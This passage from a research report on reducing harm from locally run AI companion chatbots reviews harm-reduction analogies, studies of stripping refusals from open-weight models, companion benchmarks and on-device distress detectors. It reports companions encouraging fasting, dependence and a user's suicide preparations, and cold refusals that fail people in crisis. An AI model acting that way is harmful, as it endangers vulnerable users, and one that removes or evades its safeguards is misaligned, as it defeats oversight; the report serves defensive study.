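| People who use drugs | 8,686 | 100 | 98.3% |
| Family, friends and other community members | 239 | 10 | 95.0% |
| Police | 1,200 | 93 | 92.4% |

People who use drugs had the best results with naloxone, perhaps because they were already in the room when the overdose happened. They can clearly use it successfully without a professional present. But the survival rates don't show how many lives naloxone saved, because there was no comparison group and some people survive an overdose without it.

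Follow-up was also limited. Many programmes learned what had happened only when a participant came back for more naloxone or another service. In the studies that relied on this, the median programme had follow-up data for 10.5% of participants. Participants whose friend had died may have been less likely to return.

Comparing whole communities avoids some of these problems. Fischer and colleagues describe results from Massachusetts, where overdose death rates were 27% lower in communities with some enrolment in naloxone programmes than in communities with none, and 46% lower in those with more enrolment. However, places that set up such programmes may also differ in other ways that affect deaths.

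A large randomised trial had a less encouraging result. *Communities That HEAL Intervention and Mortality Including Polysubstance Overdose Deaths* (Freisthler, Chahine and colleagues, 2024) describes a programme in 67 communities in four US states, home to 8.2 million adults. The researchers randomly assigned 34 communities to start immediately, while the other 33 waited and kept their usual services. Local coalitions chose from measures including naloxone, medication for addiction and safer prescribing, and the programme also ran publicity campaigns.

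Overdose deaths were 8% lower in the communities that started the programme immediately, but the plausible range was from 22% lower to 7% higher. Deaths involving both an opioid and a stimulant other than cocaine were 37% lower. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but these deaths were a secondary outcome. *Organizational perspectives on the impacts of scaling up overdose education* confirms that the programme did not significantly reduce opioid overdose deaths.

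The trial can't isolate the effect of naloxone, because it compared a package of measures with existing services that may have included naloxone too. Its results suggest that a remedy that works well for one person may be hard to turn into fewer deaths across a county. Part of the difficulty is getting the remedy to the right people. *Comparing Projected Fatal Overdose Outcomes and Costs* (Zang, Bessey and colleagues, 2022) modelled several ways of distributing 10,000 extra naloxone kits a year in Rhode Island. The best one gave them to people who inject drugs, in the areas with the greatest need, and was projected to prevent 25.3% of opioid overdose deaths.

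### Help for people who are alone

A second person has to give naloxone, but most opioid deaths involve people who use drugs alone at home, according to *Determining the feasibility for an overdose prevention line to support substance users* (Ritchie and Ghosh, 2022). Telephone lines and apps let these people arrange their own supervision. A caller gives an operator their location and a contact number before taking the drug. If the caller stops responding, the operator sends an ambulance or, on some lines, alerts someone nearby who has naloxone. Some apps use a countdown timer instead, and call for help if the user doesn't stop it.

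*Virtual overdose monitoring services/mobile overdose response services* (Rioux, Enns and Ghosh, 2023) compiles records from 11 such services in Canada and the United States. By May 2023, the services had responded to 299 suspected overdoses. The researchers estimated that these responses had prevented 135 deaths, with a range of 35 to 234.

That estimate depends almost entirely on an assumption about how many people would have died without help. Published estimates of the risk of dying from an unwitnessed overdose range from 10% to 80%. The researchers treated every value in that range as equally likely, which gives an average of 45%, and 45% of 299 is 135. Many of the services also didn't check whether the person had survived. Even if the estimate is right, 135 is fewer than the number of people who die of drug poisoning in Canada in a week, based on the paper's figure of 21 a day.

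A large part of the problem is that few people use the services. Rioux and colleagues report that many people don't know about them, and that some lack a phone, mobile data or a signal. One app, Naxos Neighbors, had 214 downloads and 42 active volunteers, but had not saved anyone. Another app had never triggered an emergency response.

Canada's national line did better. *Association of drug overdoses and user characteristics* analyses its 6,528 completed calls between December 2020 and April 2023. In 61% of them, the caller wanted supervision while taking drugs. Another 26% were for mental health support, so the line also reached people in distress but not in immediate physical danger. Seventy-seven calls involved an overdose that needed help in person.

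Therapy can also be anonymous. Lätth, Landgren and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy*, tested an eight-week online course called Prevent It for adults who viewed child sexual abuse material. Shame and fear of prosecution keep many of these people away from ordinary treatment. The researchers advertised mainly on forums on the darknet, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities. Participants didn't have to give a name and could eventually join without an email address, but each had a therapist who sent written feedback every week.

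The researchers randomly assigned 160 people to Prevent It or to a placebo course of similar length that left out the therapy's main techniques. Self-reported viewing time fell more in the Prevent It group, but the difference was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small by the usual standards. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Reduced use of child sexual abuse material after online CBT* (2022), both groups reduced their viewing substantially, and about half of those who still answered at eight or twelve weeks reported no viewing in the past week. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of that improvement would have happened anyway.

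Few people completed the course. The website registered 5,504 visits, though some people may have visited more than once, and 160 people entered the trial, about 3% of the number of visits. Of the 80 people assigned to Prevent It, 23 completed none of the eight modules and 14 completed all eight. In the placebo group, 4 completed none and 27 completed all. The placebo course began by asking people to reflect on taking part in a study, while Prevent It asked them to start analysing their behaviour. Lätth and colleagues suggest that a gentler opening might keep more people in the course.

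No later trial has confirmed the result. *Effectiveness of a web-based intervention for individuals who committed sexual offenses* (Fromberger, Schröder and colleagues, 2026, draft manuscript) tested another online course with therapists on 369 people in Germany convicted of sexual offences against children. The course had no significant effect on the main measure of risk. But these participants were under court supervision, and the researchers told them that their supervision officers could read some of their answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about anonymous help.

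A trial of a second version of Prevent It ended in February 2025 with 203 participants, according to a registry entry copied in BiotechHunter's *Prevent It 2.0/GPP*, but its results do not appear to be public yet. There is even less evidence for help without a therapist. *Web-Based Initiatives to Prevent Sexual Offense Perpetration* describes Troubled Desire, an anonymous self-help app for people with a sexual interest in children, but found no published data on whether it works.

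### Restricting supply

Lockable boxes made little difference in Sri Lanka, but the government had already started banning the most dangerous pesticides. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* reports that three products had caused 75% of the fatal pesticide poisonings in a study of hospital patients. The government phased out imports of all three between 2008 and 2011. Farmers could still buy other pesticides, and average rice yields rose over the period.

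*Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) used police records to track suicides after the bans. Between 2011 and 2015, pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 people, and suicides by all methods fell from 18.3 to 14.3. The study also projected the 2001 to 2010 trend forward to estimate deaths without the bans. By that estimate, there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides in 2015 and 495 fewer suicides overall.

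The second figure is smaller because other methods became more common than expected from the earlier trend. The paper puts this increase at 394 extra deaths in one place and 645 in another. Some people probably switched methods, but the total still fell.

This was not a randomised trial, and unemployment was falling at the same time, but Knipe and colleagues argue that gradual changes like this can't explain such a sudden drop. Research elsewhere supports them. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* found that pesticide suicides fell in 19 of 23 studies of restrictions, which covered 15 countries.

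After the pesticide bans, someone who attempted suicide with whatever pesticide was in the house was more likely to survive. The bans could therefore save lives without preventing attempts or needing the cooperation of a person in crisis. But the authorities could identify the worst products and stop them at the border, and farmers had substitutes. Without those advantages, a ban might have achieved much less.

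### Does harm reduction encourage the activity?

Safer injection facilities have led more people to enter detoxification, and studies have not shown that they increase social disorder. Programmes that house people without requiring them to give up alcohol or drugs have reduced drinking. Syringe exchanges have brought people into contact with other medical and social services. Hawk and colleagues cite these results in reply to critics who argue that anything short of abstinence enables and encourages drug use, and so harms the community more.

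This is a brief summary by supporters of harm reduction, one of whom worked for the Harm Reduction Coalition, and social disorder isn't the same as drug use. Still, if offering help without demanding abstinence generally encouraged people to carry on, these programmes should have produced different results. The Prevent It trial also suggests that it doesn't, since both groups reported less viewing.

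All these results concern people who were already involved in the activity. None of them measures whether making something safer attracts newcomers, which is harder to test. The larger the benefit, the more newcomers it would take to cancel it out. If newcomers suffer as much harm as existing users, a measure that cuts each user's harm by 40% would still reduce the total unless the number of users grew by more than 67%. The optional tool in the earlier example prevents only 2.4% of the harm, so on the same assumption, growth of about 2.5% would cancel its benefit.

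The objection is therefore most serious for a measure that does little for each user but makes the activity sound safe. A warning inside software that people already have is unlikely to attract new users, but a campaign promoting "safe" local companions might, especially if it drew people away from a hosted service that protected them better.

A safeguard can also do harm without encouraging risky behavior. The lockable boxes could have brought pesticide closer to people at risk. This is one reason to test even well-meant safeguards before promoting them widely.

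### What local companions have and lack

Each method depended on circumstances that local companions offer only in part, if at all.

| Method | What helped it work, or would have | Do local companions offer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Make the product safer | A maker or seller who controls the version that nearly everyone gets | Partly: developers control what they release, but other people can alter it |
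| Equip the user | A tool that fits into what the person already does | Possibly: people open a front-end for every chat, but can remove any safeguard in it |
| Equip people nearby | An emergency that others can see, and a remedy that works quickly | Rarely: the chat is private, and dependence or delusion may develop slowly |
| Offer anonymous help | People who want help and trust the service | Possibly: some users may want help, but nobody has measured how many |
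| Restrict supply | A few especially dangerous products, a place to stop them, and substitutes | Mostly not: substitutes exist, but there are thousands of uncensored models and people can copy them freely |

The biggest gap may be that nobody can yet rank models or character cards by how much they harm their users. Sri Lankan researchers could count deaths by pesticide and identify the three that caused the most. It is reasonable to suspect warm, agreeable replies, but they are part of what people want from a companion, so removing them would be more like banning all pesticides than banning the worst three.

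Local companions also have no equivalent of naloxone. The closest candidate is a protocol Goel and colleagues tested for answering suicidal messages, but they did not try it on uncensored models, and better replies would not prove that it reduces suicides.

Who offers the help may also matter. People who use drugs were among the first to receive naloxone, and they used it well. *Expanding conceptualizations of harm reduction* notes that when public health bodies took over such services, the communities that used them lost control of them. Members of r/LocalLLaMA already resent safety filters as paternalistic, so they may take a warning more seriously from another hobbyist, or from the person who wrote their character card, than from OpenAI.

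## Which safeguards can be built into a model before its weights are released?

A developer can't correct copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so any protection meant for every user has to be in the weights on the day of release. Like selling paracetamol in smaller packs, this makes the product safer without users having to do anything. But people also share altered copies, so a built-in safeguard protects everyone only if it still works after the model is altered.

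Developers have three main options. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. They can train refusals to withstand later changes to the weights. They can also train the model to behave well in ordinary conversation, including when a user is lonely, mistaken or in danger.

### Leaving dangerous facts out

Removing a model's refusals is dangerous partly because the model already contains the information it withheld. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether such information could be kept out of a model. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents related to biological weapons. A keyword search flagged suspect documents, and for some models a small classifier then selected which of these to discard. The strictest filter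 removed 8 to 9% of documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge, but no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology that didn't list possible answers. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 rounds of further training on about 300 million tokens of biology text. The models were substantially resistant to this training, while earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred rounds. Further training on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid a different defence that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous topics.

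This resistance has limits. The 10,000 rounds took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, so a determined group could do more. O'Brien and colleagues think good teaching material may be the bigger obstacle, because the public biology dataset they used and its related tests cost over $200,000 to produce. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when the prompt contained it. Adding the scrambling defence prevented this, but no model withstood further training combined with such information in the prompt. On a home computer, a web search or a character card could supply that information.

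### Does this suit companions?

Some of the harm a companion can do depends on the facts it knows. A person in a suicidal crisis may ask about methods, and a person with an eating disorder may ask how to hide weight loss. Facts about overdoses appear in medical advice, news reports and novels, unlike facts about biological weapons, which come from a small set of specialised documents. A companion also needs some facts about overdoses to recognise an emergency when a user mentions having taken too many tablets.

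Most of the harms described earlier need no special knowledge. Replika's promise to support a day without food required only a tendency to agree. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which is precise and comes from few documents, from propensities, such as producing abusive text or trying to comply with harmful requests. They suspect that filtering works only for knowledge. Two other research groups found that models trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these groups, filtering didn't consistently help them resist fine-tuning.

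One possible explanation is that a model needs examples of bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. If so, a companion trained without any stories about controlling partners might be worse at noticing that a user's partner is controlling. This is speculation, but even if filtering the training data for companion harms worked, it would also remove qualities that users want. Warmth is much of what people want from a companion, and many adults want sexual language too. A model that had never read a love scene or a villain's threats would also write fiction poorly.

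Developers may be able to reduce flattery through training, but they can't filter it out as they could a list of pathogens, because it is hard to separate from kindness. Few people explicitly ask for flattery, which seems to make it a better target, but many prefer an agreeable model.

### Making refusals survive alteration

To measure how much danger refusals prevent, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI compared Llama and Qwen models before and after removing their safeguards (*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, 2025). The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of requests for help with biological weapons, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed the models' scores on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge.

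The study estimates a model's dangerous ability by multiplying its compliance rate by its score on the knowledge test. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, scored about 55% on the test, and the largest, with 405 billion, scored about 85%. If both complied with 95% of requests, their dangerous ability would be 0.52 and 0.81. If they complied with 5%, both would be below 0.05. The "safety gap" is the difference between a model's results before and after it is altered, and it grows with size because larger models know more. The method overstates small models' ability, since guessing would earn about 25% on a test with four options.

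The growth of the gap matters less for companions, because a small model can agree with a delusion or encourage fasting as readily as a large one. It matters more that one method of removing refusals did little damage to the model's other abilities, as in the study of criminal courts. People who download such a model may not notice any loss that would make them return to the original.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI and presented in August 2026, tested nine kinds of alteration on 21 open-weight models. None had more than 8 billion parameters, so people commonly run models of these sizes at home. For each model, the researchers looked for the alteration that produced the most harmful replies while lowering its score on a test of general ability by no more than a tenth. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, where 1 means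 a fully compliant, specific and convincing reply. After the most harmful alteration, every model scored above 0.74.

Five of the 21 models tested in University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* were research versions of a single Llama model to which other groups had added defences, although the paper describes all 21 as among the most popular open-weight models. These five are the most informative because their defences were meant to resist alteration. The best of them reduced the worst result from 0.88 to 0.76, but it scored only 0.18 for general ability even before it was altered, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. Part of that drop came from answering in the wrong format, but the model also got more answers wrong. Another defended version kept its general ability, but its worst result was 0.87, almost the same as the undefended model's.

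Hossain and colleagues also tested seven published defences on three models. None withstood the full range of alterations without damaging the model. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, found that refusals were not uniformly harder to remove from newer models.

The defences did better against milder changes. When only a small share of the new training examples were harmful, one carefully tuned defence cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score after fine-tuning from 0.56 to 0.07. On a Llama model, the same defence cut the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. In a separate comparison, one defended Llama model had an average score of 0.26 after entirely harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended version.

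A defence that fails against deliberate removal might still help companions by limiting the accidental weakening that comes with roleplay fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues didn't test roleplay fine-tuning, so we don't know whether it would work there. Even if it does, the defence would preserve only refusals.

### Training good behaviour into ordinary conversation

The third approach needs a description of what a good companion does. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional companionship, gives its lowest safety mark to a model that misses a crisis, encourages dependence or answers distress with a cold, bureaucratic refusal. The highest mark goes to a model that stays present and warm, declines to act as a clinician, directs the user to real help when necessary and doesn't promise that it will always be there.

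Clinical arguments support penalizing cold refusals. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) argues that a crisis is the wrong time to withhold emotional support. A teenager who confides in someone for the first time and gets a standard helpline message may feel dismissed and not try again. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people who had used chatbots for mental health support described refusals as a break in a supportive relationship. Some wanted the model to keep a supportive tone even when it limited what it would do.

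A developer could train this behaviour by showing the model many examples of good replies, much as developers already teach refusals. The examples would have to show the model how to respond, because recognising danger isn't enough. Goel and colleagues told eight models that the posts they were answering showed signs of suicidal thinking. On posts from the support forum, this made faulty replies more common in four of the eight and didn't significantly reduce them in any. Some models refused less but gave more false information, including details of unsuitable or unreliable support services.

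The clinicians' protocol, by contrast, significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons across the eight models and three collections of posts. It sorts messages into three levels of concern. At the highest level, the model focuses on immediate safety, crisis services and people the user trusts. At the middle level, it acknowledges the person's feelings, asks directly whether they are safe and encourages them to seek support. At the lowest level, it listens without treating ordinary sadness as an emergency.

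In these experiments the protocol was part of the prompt, where a home user could delete it. A developer could instead use the protocol to write thousands of example replies and train the model on them, so that the behaviour was built into the weights. Goel and colleagues leave open how well models would learn the behaviour this way. Such training would help people who use the original model at home, even if altering the model undid it.

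### What companion benchmarks show about open-weight models

A few benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, now cover companionship. One is *INTIMA*, from Hugging Face (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025). The researchers started with 53 detailed Reddit posts about emotional relationships with AI and identified 31 kinds of behaviour in them, such as giving the model a name, confiding about loneliness or preferring the model to people. They then used three open-weight models to write 368 test messages.

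They gave these messages to two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, and two hosted ones. Another model judged whether each reply encouraged the relationship, for example by claiming feelings, or set a boundary, for example by suggesting human company. All four encouraged the relationship more than they set boundaries, Gemma-3 by the widest margin and Phi-4 by the narrowest. When users expressed love, Phi-4 told them it was "not a person", while Gemma-3 welcomed being given a name.

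That contrast suggests that developers' choices affect how models act as companions as well as what they refuse. But more boundaries aren't always better. Someone who has set up a fantasy romance doesn't want every reply to remind them that the character is software, and users would soon look for a model that doesn't do this. Another limitation is that INTIMA tests isolated messages, with no character card.

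In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whole conversations. They created 1,300 combinations of user, companion character and situation, and had another model play each user and press for a particular kind of bad behaviour. The companion model received the character's description but no warning that this was a test. A conversation counted as unsafe if the companion showed the behaviour at any point.

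| Open-weight model | Unsafe after one reply | Unsafe after seven replies |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.7% | 9.9% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 57.9% |

Because the simulated users were trying to cause failures, these figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The worst open-weight model, which can run on a powerful home computer once compressed, failed about six times as often after seven replies as the best two. Hosted models from closed developers varied just as widely, so open weights don't in themselves make a model a bad companion.

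Across all ten models tested, the share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% with one reply to 28.1% with seven. A test with only one reply misses most of the failures, because 84% of the seven-reply conversations that became unsafe did so in the second reply or later. The rise doesn't prove that safeguards weaken during a conversation, since seven replies also give a model seven chances to fail. If every reply carried an independent 9.8% risk, about 51% of the seven-reply conversations would contain a failure.

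General safety training also seems to cover harm in relationships less well than other dangers. The five safest models, three of them open-weight, failed more often in tests of disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity (9.5%) than in the nine other categories, which include hate speech, self-harm and drug use (6.4%).

What a user has already confided can also affect a model's replies. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave models equally intimate messages after different conversation histories, then scored the replies with INTIMA and two other benchmarks. Replies differed depending on how much the user had already confided, especially in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view of a situation. Most of these differences were still detectable, though smaller, several messages after the conversation returned to small talk. A local companion may have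 months of confidences in its notes, so a developer who tests only new conversations could miss how it will behave.

These studies tested only developers' own releases, not altered versions. Anyone could run the same benchmarks on an altered version of an open-weight model and compare the results with the original's.

### Would safeguards that users don't resent last longer?

Volunteers remove refusals because refusals get in their way. There is probably little demand for a model that ignores a person in danger, so safeguards that users don't resent may be more likely than refusals to remain after a model is modified.

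A user role-playing a detective story might write, in brackets, that they aren't all right and are frightened of being alone tonight. A good companion would pause the story, speak plainly, ask whether they are safe and help them think of someone to call. It could offer to resume the story another time. It would not interrupt the story if only the detective was in despair.

Such a safeguard might last because people who alter models would not want to remove it. It may also depend on different patterns in the weights from those that produce refusals, so suppressing refusals would leave the safeguard working.

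The closest evidence again comes from the experiments in which Goel and colleagues suppressed refusal. In all six comparisons, outright refusals fell to less than 3% of their original rate, but the models still named the risk of suicide or self-harm 54% to 83% as often as before.

This is only weak support. The alteration targeted refusals, so they were bound to fall more than mentions of risk. Naming a risk is also much less than offering useful help, and the replies usually had more faults once refusal was removed. Some of the original replies may have named the risk as part of a refusal, in which case removing the refusal would also remove the mention of risk.

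In a more encouraging experiment, Phi-4-mini refused 1.7% of the forum posts with the clinicians' protocol in its prompt. When the researchers artificially restored part of its tendency to refuse, refusals rose to 10.5%. Yet only 3.7% of its replies had a fault, compared with 44.7% without the protocol, and nearly all still named the risk. Good replies and refusals therefore seem at least partly separate in that model. But the good replies depended on instructions in the prompt, and nobody tested the protocol with refusal fully suppressed.

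The hypothesis may well fail, however, because fine-tuning for roleplay teaches a model to stay in character, while this safeguard requires it to break character. Even a well-meaning hobbyist could erase the safeguard by accident, and few people would notice, because most users never test what their companion does in an emergency.

Users may still resent the safeguard. Participants in *Beyond the Single Turn* also felt let down by soft refusals, in which a chatbot steers the conversation elsewhere. One preferred a blunt refusal because it was at least easy to recognise. A companion that stopped every tragic scene to ask about the user's safety would soon annoy people, and somebody would publish a version that didn't interrupt. The hypothesis is plausible only if the safeguard rarely mistakes fiction for a real crisis.

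### An experiment that would test it

The test would measure how often the same models refuse dangerous requests, and how often they offer help when a user steps out of a story in distress, before and after modification. Researchers could begin with three or four open-weight models of the sizes people run at home. They would first train each model until it did both reliably, because a model that seldom offered help to begin with could show little decline after modification. They would then compare five versions of each model.

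| Version | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Before modification | How often the model refuses and how often it offers help |
| Refusals removed | Whether the offer of help disappears along with them |
| Fine-tuned for roleplay | Whether learning to stay in character erases the offer |
| Both changes | What happens in a typical uncensored roleplay model |
| Fine-tuned on unrelated, harmless text | Whether any further training has the same effect |

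Every version would receive the same dangerous requests, as in the compliance test described earlier, and the same scripted stories. In half the stories, the user would step out of the story in distress. In the other half, only a character would be in distress, to measure how often the model interrupts without reason. The stories should vary in length and include character cards, given what Liao and colleagues and Kwok and colleagues found about longer conversations. Clinicians would judge a sample of the replies without knowing which version wrote each one, and a model could score the rest once its judgements matched theirs.

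About 300 distress stories per version would usually be enough to detect a fall in offers of help from 80% to 70%. The main result would be the share of each behaviour that remained after modification. For example, a model that went from refusing 90% of dangerous requests to refusing 9% would have kept a tenth of its refusals. If it went from offering help in 80% of the distress stories to 60%, it would have kept three quarters of its offers of help. The hypothesis predicts that models from several families will keep a clearly larger share of their offers of help than of their refusals, without a large rise in needless interruptions.

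The researchers would also have to measure how much users resent each safeguard, or they would learn only that one behaviour is sturdier than another. They could ask people who enjoy roleplay to try both safeguards in fictional scenes and say which they would switch off. To separate resentment from other differences, they could train one model to offer help tactfully and another to make the same offer intrusively, then see whether hobbyists who adapted the models kept the tactful version more often.

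A mixed result would also be useful. If offers of help survived refusal removal but not roleplay fine-tuning, the hobbyists who make roleplay models would be best placed to preserve them. They could add examples to their training data in which the model steps out of the story.

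## What can chat software, peers, families and clinicians do?

Users usually keep the same chat software when they change models, so a safeguard built into that software could work with any model, including an uncensored one. The software's developers could also improve the safeguard after release. Users can still switch it off, so they will keep it on only if they find it worthwhile.

### A distress detector on the user's own computer

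A companion that stays in character can miss an emergency. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested hosted companions on users simulated by a language model. One of these users, a widow, described her preparations for suicide to a character called Marcus. Marcus called them "loving," "practical," and "beautiful", and did not mention a crisis service in 20 turns. In another conversation, a content filter interrupted, but the character carried on afterwards and still did not direct the user to help.

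A guard model, separate from the companion model and its story, could check whether the user may be in danger. Each time the user sends a message, the front-end would pass a copy, along with the recent conversation, to this smaller model on the same computer. The guard model would estimate how likely it is that the person is in danger, and if its score exceeded a chosen threshold, the front-end would show a note with a phone number beside the chat. No text would have to leave the computer.

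Suitable guard models already exist. In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) trained two, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to tell imminent danger from ordinary talk about depression, past trauma or "drowning in work". For the test, psychologists played patients in 67 conversations with an AI therapist, and other psychologists labelled each message. When the researchers set the models to catch 90% of the dangerous messages, the smaller one wrongly flagged 4.1% of the safe messages and the larger one 3.1%. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, a general-purpose guard model, wrongly flagged 6.6%, and its smallest version 71.3%. Only about 42 of the 1,134 messages were dangerous, so these results are less precise than they look.

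A separate detector seems necessary because chat models are poor at noticing danger. In *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of AI for family caregivers, four well-known models detected on average 37% of explicit crisis statements and 14% of indirect ones. Another model graded the responses, and the results are provisional.

Even at 4 bits per weight, a guard model with 4 billion parameters takes up about 2 GB of memory, so it won't fit on a 6 GB graphics card that already holds a 4.9 GB companion. The user would have to run the guard more slowly on the computer's main processor or accept a smaller companion. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes a much lighter model that runs on an ordinary processor. It checks only the companion's replies, one at a time, for encouragement of suicide or instructions for it. It scored almost perfectly on 1,200 synthetic examples and caught about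 89% of a smaller set of indirect and coded ones. It might have caught Marcus, but it can't detect that a user is in danger when the companion changes the subject.

Detection is more useful if it improves the companion's next reply. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) built a layer that does this without changing the chat model's weights. A small classifier reads each message in context. If it flags possible danger, a slower model checks whether the user is describing a current risk, using a metaphor or recalling the past. If the risk seems real, the layer adds clinical guidance to the prompt before the chat model answers.

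Five psychologists rated the replies without knowing that some came from a model with the layer and others from a model without it. With the layer, the estimated chance of a proper response rose from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model that, once compressed, can run on a powerful home computer. For GPT-5-chat, a hosted model, it rose from 62.9% to 88.5%.

For local companions this may be the most promising result so far. The clinicians' protocol that Goel and colleagues tested was always in the prompt, whereas this guidance appears only when the layer detects a risk, so it would not affect most fiction. But the patients were simulated, and the models were developers' own releases, so it isn't clear that an uncensored model playing a jealous lover would follow the guidance as well as they did. In about a fifth of the dangerous conversations, the layer also flagged the risk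 at least two messages later than the psychologists did.

### SHIELD, a supervisor for unhealthy relationships

A companion can harm a user even when there is no crisis. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIELD, a set of instructions that turns an ordinary language model into a supervisor. The supervisor looks for five problems: encouraging excessive attachment, crossing boundaries, roleplaying abuse or crime, manipulating the user into staying, and encouraging isolation. When it finds one, it adds a warning to the conversation.

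To test it, the researchers had language models write 100 prompts, 18 for each problem and 10 technical questions as controls. Some prompts were reasonable ways to discuss feelings, and others were meant to provoke a bad reply. The researchers gave every prompt to five models. Two attempts failed for technical reasons, leaving 498 conversations of one message and one reply. A team member with experience as a psychotherapist judged 64 of these conversations (12.9%) concerning.

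| | SHIELD intervened | SHIELD did not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Concerning conversations | 38 | 26 |
| Appropriate conversations | 22 | 411 |

SHIELD caught 59% of the concerning conversations and wrongly interrupted 5% of the others. Ben-Zion and colleagues say this cut the rate of concerning content from 12.9% to 5.2%, but the lower figure leaves out bad replies that triggered a warning. No users took part, so the study didn't test whether anyone would heed the warning.

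These results came from a supervising model that is too large for most home computers. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, SHIELD caught half of the concerning conversations and wrongly interrupted 6.7% of the rest. The paper reports that this smaller supervisor also reduced the rate to 5.2%, but missing half of the 64 concerning conversations would leave 6.4%. Llama Guard 4, a model made for safety checks, caught none of the concerning conversations. SHIELD caught 59% when its instructions defined each problem in detail, but only 30% when they just named the problems.

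Even a 5% error rate would be hard to tolerate, because someone who exchanges 200 messages with a companion in an evening would get about ten unjustified warnings. Ben-Zion and colleagues also expect that people may switch off a supervisor that slows the conversation. Each test conversation had only one exchange, so the study provides little evidence about dependence, which develops over weeks.

People also disagree about what counts as a problem. The definitions came from a mostly male, European team with backgrounds in psychiatry and neuroscience, and the researchers acknowledge that companion users should have a say. One of SHIELD's warning signs is a companion that claims genuine feelings, which many people want from a romantic character. A front-end could let users choose what to watch for. Someone might be happy with declarations of love but want to know when the character starts belittling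 their friends.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 100,000 companion sessions include 100 in which the user is in crisis, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The detector would miss 10 crises and raise 1,998 false alarms alongside 90 true ones, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real.

Those would be good error rates, but crises are so rare that flagging even a small percentage of the other sessions would produce many false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI accepts some false alarms for the same reason doctors do when they screen for a rare disease. The next table shows how much the result depends on how common crises are and how often the detector raises a false alarm, assuming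 it catches 90% of crises.

| Crises per 100,000 sessions | Other sessions wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 90 | 799 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 900 | 792 | 53% |

The last row resembles a real service, Ash, a hosted chatbot made for mental health support. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Beyond Simulations*. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found signs of suicide risk or self-harm in six. A language model reviewed the same conversations and flagged those six and five others. Crises are probably rarer among companion users in general than among people who seek out a mental health service, so a smaller share of a local detector's alarms is likely to be real.

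The same study shows why one detector isn't enough. Across 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 with signs of suicide risk or self-harm that Ash's live detector had missed. In 77 of them, the chatbot had already pointed the user to help, but an uncensored companion might not do the same. People also express danger in ways that detectors aren't built to recognise. One Ash user had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm, and the detector didn't flag it.

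False alarms may be bearable for any one user. If the software checks each session once, with a 2% error rate, a person who has one session a day would see a false alarm about every 50 days. Checking every message would be much more intrusive. At the larger MindGuard model's error rate of 3.1%, someone who sends 100 messages in an evening would set off about three false alarms, so a front-end would need to limit how often it shows the note. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes one such limit for the company's hosted chatbot, where a crisis banner doesn't reappear for about two hours.

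### What fiction does to a detector

Roleplay makes false alarms more common because despair, threats and death are normal in stories. If 5,000 of the 100,000 sessions feature a suicidal character and the detector wrongly flags half of them, false alarms rise to about 4,400, and only 2% of all alarms are real.

Software needs context to distinguish a character's distress from the user's. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of companion conversations, used a model to label its data and instructed it to check whether the user was roleplaying before treating a statement as genuine. A small guard model on a home computer may be worse at this. Zhang and Ren, in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, found that self-harm detectors trained on text such as social media posts became almost unusable on other material because of false refusals. Few detectors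 will have been trained on long stories in which the user narrates a character in the third person.

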